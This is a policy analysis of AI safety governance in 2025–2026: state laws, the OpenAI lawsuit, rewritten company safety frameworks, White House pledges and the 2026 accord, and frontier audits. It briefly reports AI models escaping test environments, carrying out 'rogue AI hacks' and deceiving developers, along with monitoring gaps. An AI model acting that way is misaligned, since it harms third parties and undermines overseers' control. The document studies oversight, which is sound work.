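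### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the complaint concerned OpenAI's Astra models. If the Midas Project is right, this is the kind of case legislators wrote SB 53 to address, because breaking a voluntary promise would now violate California law. It is still an allegation, and California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 from anyone.

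SB 53 was less useful after hacks involving OpenAI that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) described as the first by rogue AI. The law's reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody, the incident can easily fall outside the definition.

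SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that merely increased the risk of a catastrophe, including some in which a model acted on its own. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the narrower law, SB 53, had been a mistake. A broader definition of a reportable incident would produce more false alarms, but a state that passed a law to gather evidence would presumably want reports of hacks.

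In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. On 29 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law.

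California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a very old legal doctrine that applies whether or not a company has published a framework. It may allow California to punish conduct that SB 53 misses, though the state will have to persuade a court to apply it to a new kind of harm.

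### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Even so, the first serious federal draft borrowed heavily from state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Its section on frontier AI had the same core requirements as the state laws, including published frameworks and risk assessments. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

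By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the news outlet Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much else they require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
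- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three has become law. If Congress behaves like the state legislatures that CSIS studied, it will probably remove the power to block models before it passes anything. But CSIS's analysis ends in June 2026, before California began investigating OpenAI, and legislators may have become more willing to overrule the companies since then.

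## When companies rewrite their own safety frameworks

State laws in California, New York and Illinois hold AI developers to safety frameworks that the developers can rewrite, and several companies have rewritten theirs since 2025. Some changes tightened the rules. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

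### Anthropic drops the lone pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy made the promise explicit. If a model needed better protection against theft than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another equally capable one: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4.

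Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, released in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training of equally capable or stronger models | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
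| A model greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic must at least protect it against theft by governments | Similar protection is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic plans ambitious security research |
| A competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but its board and an oversight trust must approve if the case rests largely on competitors' risks |
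| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with new models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Version 3.0 still obliges Anthropic to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must wait until its own measures match theirs. If three companies have similar models and one of them is careless, neither condition applies and Anthropic may continue. This is probably the most likely situation in a close race.

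The burden of proof has changed too. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is uncertain about competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to judge them.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. In April it clarified that it can still pause when no rule requires it to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on policy changes, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. It also stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now requires that at least 200 employees see them.

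The July revision also narrowed the threshold for when a model can dramatically accelerate AI research. Crossing it requires Anthropic to commission an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and also triggers the duty to delay. If AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, Anthropic now counts this as below the threshold, because it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That explanation is reasonable, but the narrower definition postpones both the review and the duty to delay.

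### OpenAI and the careless competitor

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

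These conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement. But if every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for those at its Critical level. Both levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model with more than "medium risk", but that limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Comparing it directly with the new levels therefore makes the change look larger than it was.

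OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it did not meet the company's new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing. OpenAI's earlier Critical level had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to dismiss as minor.

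### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind loosened one part of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and tightened others. In February 2025 it described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and drew much more criticism, probably because its original promise was firmer. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff use.

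Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold if criminals could already get the same help elsewhere, even though Meta had no separate clause about competitors.

In August 2025 xAI replaced a draft with a framework that contained numerical limits. One of them allowed the company to deploy a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. Outsiders can check this rule more easily than a promise to take appropriate measures, but a model that lies 45% of the time on the test would pass.

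### The case for rewriting

The first reason Anthropic gives for version 3.0 is that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

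Early thresholds were partly guesses, and some were too cautious. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that the level it had chosen did not justify them, and that the ability should trigger further tests instead. A company that never revised such rules would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

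The argument about competitors is harder to answer. If the most careful company stops, its customers and researchers may move to less careful ones, and it loses influence over how the technology develops. An Anthropic executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

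Some of the old promises may also have been impossible to keep. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, so it could have kept its promise to pause on paper by filling them in with easy requirements. It argued that this would have defeated the purpose, and openly withdrawing a promise is indeed better than keeping it only in name.

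In exchange, Anthropic offers more information. Its risk reports must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of those goals: it had started its ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. These duties apply every few months, while the promise to pause might never have applied. But starting a project is an easy goal to meet, and a risk report does not stop a company from training a model it describes as dangerous.

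### OpenAI pauses on its own

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, OpenAI partially paused work on its upcoming model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

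OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published later that month, disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

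OpenAI's two-week pause is some of the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face hacks, which did not involve Astra, so the framework was not the only cause. A two-week pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite one. Still, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors, which weakens the claim that no company can do so.

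The episode also supported an earlier criticism of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still defining stricter security requirements for its research during the weeks it was deciding whether Astra was Critical.

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, but it does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework. It has since proposed that developers agree on shared limits and prove that their safeguards work before exceeding those limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. The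 proposal does not define the first threshold.

### Why critics do not trust the revisions

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. People had chosen to work for Anthropic, or to defend it in public, partly because of its promise to pause. That promise gave them less assurance than they thought, because the company could withdraw it when it became hard to keep.

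In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause alone. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. A group this mixed probably agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

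Other critics object to the frameworks themselves. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework requires and what it only permits. The framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, though a board committee oversees such decisions. OpenAI did reduce a risk with the Astra pause, but this does not refute Coggins and colleagues, who asked whether the framework guaranteed that it would.

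*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published in April 2026, rated AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing four of six tests from political theory. The tests included whether the people affected can challenge a decision and whether anyone outside can demand an explanation and impose consequences. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object. The ratings are one person's judgment, and the paper accepts that the commitments may have failed because they were voluntary rather than because the models were so capable. That concession helps the critics' case, since governments can change whether commitments are voluntary much more easily than they can change how capable models are.

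### Telling learning from decay

A company may rewrite its safety framework because it has learned something or because it wants to escape a rule, and its explanation may sound much the same in either case. Four questions help to distinguish the two. Did the company announce the change before it needed it? Did it leave alone any rule that was about to restrict it? Did anyone outside the company have a say? Did it replace what it removed with something outsiders can check?

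| Change | Announced before it was needed? | Left rules about to apply alone? | Outsiders had a say? | Checkable replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic allows six months between full tests instead of three, October 2024 | No | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 2025 | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, a public announcement |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Barely | No | No | No |
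| Anthropic drops the lone pause, February 2026 | Yes, but only just | No | No | Partly |

The longer test interval does badly on these questions but was probably a sensible change. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, then doubled the interval. It said the old schedule had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. The delay was trivial and the company disclosed it, so these questions can make small corrections look worse than they are.

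The May 2025 change looks more like decay, even if Anthropic was right about the risk, because it relaxed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. But a single thief could post the weights online for everyone.

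The February 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could do a junior AI researcher's work. Crossing that threshold probably wouldn't have forced a pause, because the company already had the required security and was publishing reports on sabotage risk. The next threshold required protection against theft by governments, which Anthropic might have been unable to provide. As Anthropic says, it acted before reaching that point, but it could see that it was getting closer.

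Anthropic's reasons also support some of the changes better than others. Ambiguous tests justify redesigning the thresholds, but they don't justify dropping the pause. The argument about competitors does support dropping it, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well. It had since learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. A footnote in version 2.2 already addressed that problem by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The company could have kept the pause as the normal rule and publicly invoked the exception when it needed to.

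The rewrite improved Anthropic's reporting but weakened its commitment to act on what it reports. The trust later gained the power to demand an outside review, which is an improvement, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now keeps a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to cover California's law and the EU's code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider safety work. Either company can therefore weaken its best-known promises without changing the document it shows regulators.

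### What the scores measure

Independent graders have mostly given the frameworks low marks, including a median of about 18% in the 2025 study of twelve companies. In the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, outside experts grade companies on dozens of indicators, including their frameworks, their research and how they treat whistleblowers. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while no other company scored above a D. The summer 2026 edition was still critical of the frameworks.

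Such scores help readers compare promises and give companies a reason to write clearer ones. But a grader who reads only the framework will credit a company for a strict rule it ignores. The grader will also lower a company's score for deleting a rule it was never going to follow, even though the deletion may make the framework more honest about what the company was already doing.

OpenAI's monitoring shows what a framework can leave out. The company later disclosed that, until August 2026, it monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Someone grading the 2025 framework would have had little chance of discovering that gap.

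## White House pledges without a statute, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump both collected joint promises to the White House from AI companies. A company can ignore such a promise but can't change its text, whereas it can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its board agrees. Both administrations also compelled companies to act without a new law from Congress. Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, and the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

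### Eight promises in 2023

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, among them IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outsiders (a practice known as red-teaming);
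2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. put AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

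The July text applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the July wording, a newcomer well behind OpenAI could have released its best model ever without the commitments applying to it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Some binding rules came about three months after the pledges, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used an old national defence law to require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, to tell the government about the training, the protection of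 the weights and the results of red-team tests. These requirements were a small part of a long order that applied mainly to the government itself, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report after less than 15 months. He left the voluntary promises of 2023 in place, so they outlasted the binding rule, but they were also easier to leave alone because no official had the job of checking them.

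### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues did some of that checking themselves. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question on which its own documents showed that it had kept its promise.

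The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those zeros mean little. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta also scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

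A company could have kept its word and still scored low. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its most valuable files. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if its website didn't mention it. The scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports, which might have contradicted a company's account of itself, and a company could earn the same single point for thorough testing or a token effort.

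The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models and might have scored well even without making the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as keeping them, fit the kind of company that signs, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. Such a report would at least make it easier to see what a company had started doing since it signed.

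### A voluntary framework, and then a ban

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, but on 2 June 2026 the president signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. At the start of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the president refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order also states that it creates no licensing system. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because the president had neither invoked an existing law nor obtained a new one.

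Ten days later the Commerce Department controlled a release in another way, by using export controls against Anthropic. These controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A ban on foreign users can easily shut out Americans too, because a company that sells to anyone with an email address has no simple way to check nationality.

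Anthropic had not refused to cooperate. The company said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had justified the ban with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. The White House had not previously presented export controls as a tool for this purpose, so Cato thought companies could not reasonably have expected them.

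Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### Why critics call it licensing

The June order did not formally require companies to get permission before releasing a model, but it worked much like a licensing system. Every developer had by then seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and could expect the same if it released a model that officials disliked. A sensible company would therefore not dare refuse the government's request, and would ask and wait for an answer before releasing a model.

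People who rarely agree about regulation concluded that the framework was not really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called it voluntary "in name only". Cato called it a "licensing system in disguise". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a supporter of the technology industry's freedom to innovate wrote that the order had created an involuntary approval system, and that events had proved this within the month.

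The argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI limited its release because officials asked it to. Anthropic lost access to its market after cooperating, ten days after the order was issued and before the framework existed. The ban is good evidence that the government could stop a release, but weaker evidence that it was running an orderly licensing system.

An actual licensing law would also give companies several protections they lack here, such as the ability to read the criteria in advance. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information about it as of early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.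 Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but the government could publish the procedure without revealing the test questions.

A company that is refused a licence can usually appeal the decision. OpenAI had no decision to appeal because, formally, the company itself had limited the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic did face a formal restriction, but it ended after 19 days, sooner than most courts would have ruled.

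Nobody can rely on the arrangement lasting. A new president could cancel the June order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's, and Trump himself could change his mind about the next model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This makes it hard for companies to plan. It should also worry people who want strict oversight, because officials who can block a dangerous model without giving reasons can approve one the same way.

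Still, these interventions changed conduct immediately, and no one has shown that the 2023 promises did. If officials had good evidence that Anthropic's model was dangerous, keeping it offline for 19 days was worth it, but the public has no way to judge whether they had that evidence.

### Six signatures in September

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside the test environments meant to contain them. Some AI executives called for slower development. In the last week of September, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. The idea for a joint pledge came from their conversation, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang helped gather support,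 and administration officials helped shape the text.

Trump and six executives signed it at the White House on 29 September. The document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though Trump presented it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. It fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the wording of the four commitments, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

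1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The monitoring covers areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
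3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four commitments specifies how dangerous a model must be before the company has to stop training or selling it. They do provide a series of checks. If a model under test breaks into another company's server, the monitoring should catch it. The internal team should notice if the monitoring fails, and the auditor should notice if the internal team misses that failure. The directors should then hear about it from someone other than the managers who want to release the model. This design is sensible, and large companies already handle their financial accounts in a similar way.

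The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had been among the first to make the 2023 commitments.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
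| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 6 |
| Main safety task | Test models, with outside help | Monitor models and check the monitoring |
| Outside check on the company's controls | None | An auditor or evaluator |
| Role for the board | None | An independent committee |
| Public reports | On abilities, limits and safety tests | Not among the four commitments |
| Stated penalty | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in some of the ways Wang and colleagues recommended. Anyone can tell whether a company has a board committee, but a promise to "empower" a safety team is harder to check. However, none of the four commitments requires public reporting, so outsiders could learn that a company has an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

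Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing", and said that he would name someone to oversee it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Breaking the accord is not itself illegal, but lying about it could be. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, though Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, as Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California's SB 53, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, might also apply to a signatory that lied about what its auditor had found.

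### Deadlines for December and January

The September text contained no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
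| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and review whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that didn't answer would be embarrassed. But the companies agreed only to hire auditors by the end of the year and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive the first report in 2028. The standards due in January are internal, so a company could meet that deadline with low standards. The companies also only aim to hold the board meeting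 and have not committed to it.

The commitments are still voluntary. The companies had less than a month to choose their auditors, which is little time to find someone qualified who has no ties to the company and to agree on what the auditor may see.

British organisers were also collecting pledges from AI companies at the time. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December. The Ditchley Foundation drafted these ten voluntary principles after King Charles invited AI developers to a meeting in Scotland.

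### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. Zuckerberg and the others went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while California took a year after its governor's veto to pass a weaker version of its safety bill. Companies can also change a voluntary arrangement quickly when it stops making sense. Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation "obsolete". Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

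Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, which companies also need to make models safer. Writing for Cato, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left questions unanswered. This is consistent with Cato's attack on the June interventions, because with the accord the government at least tells companies publicly what it wants from them.

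Critics object mainly that nobody can enforce the accord. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents would only grow. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Both comments appear in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), which also notes that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

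Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had a narrower objection. He welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. His change would address the accord's main weakness, because under the current text a board could keep an alarming report to itself.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered the complaint about enforcement by saying that the law would punish companies for neglecting security. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. But such lawsuits start after the damage, and critics of the accord worry about harms too large for compensation to repair.

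### Has the accord reduced demand for a law?

A Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing found that three quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Nobody appears to have repeated the question since, so there is no direct measure of whether the accord reassured the public.

In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment on environmental pledges, a promise from a whole industry reduced support for a strict law much more than a promise from half of it. The accord falls between the two. Its six signatories include the developers of the strongest American models, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which makes the accord harder to present as a promise from the whole industry. Many voters had also been reading all summer about AI models escaping from tests, so they may have trusted the companies less than the experiment's participants did.

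Congress has not visibly lost interest in legislation. By early December, two months after the accord was signed, members had put forward three proposals much stricter than the main draft from June. The accord may have reduced support for these proposals somewhat, but if so, other events that autumn, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI, probably increased it by more.

However, the accord could delay a law without changing many minds. Trump can veto a bill, and Johnson largely controls what the House votes on. Both were already reluctant to legislate, and the accord lets them answer each new proposal by saying that companies should have time to carry out their promises. The new deadlines make that answer more convincing, at least until February.

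The signatories also left room to support a law, writing in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Once the six companies have paid for auditors and board committees, a law requiring only those things would cost them little and would bind Microsoft and Amazon too. They would have much less reason to support the pending bills, which would let a regulator stop a release. If Congress acts, the accord may matter most as the milder alternative that companies offer to those bills.

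## Outside audits and certificates for frontier AI

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to engage outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. How much the public learns from these audits will depend on what each auditor has to confirm. It is much easier to confirm that a company has a procedure for managing risks than that its models are safe, but a press release can make the two sound alike. Much will also depend on who hires the auditor, and the best evidence on that comes from a trial with factories in India.

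### Four statements an auditor could sign

| What the auditor confirms | What the auditor examines | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a process for managing AI risks | Policies, records and staff responsibilities | The company may knowingly accept serious risks |
| A model passed or failed certain tests | One version of the model | The model may behave differently outside the tests |
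| The company followed its own safety framework | Decisions and records | The framework may ask very little |
| The risk is acceptably low | The model, its safeguards and the company | The auditor may misjudge the danger |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It works much like ISO 14001, the environmental standard. The organisation needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, a way of assessing risks, and regular reviews. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

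Such a certificate can be accurate and still mislead a buyer. Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon. They record the risk, a senior manager accepts it because competitors sell similar models, and the developer releases the model. The auditor sees that everyone followed the procedure and renews the certificate. When a hospital asks whether the model is safe, the sales team truthfully answers that an independent body has certified the company under the international standard for managing AI. The hospital will probably conclude that someone tested the model and found it safe, but the certifier may never have used it.

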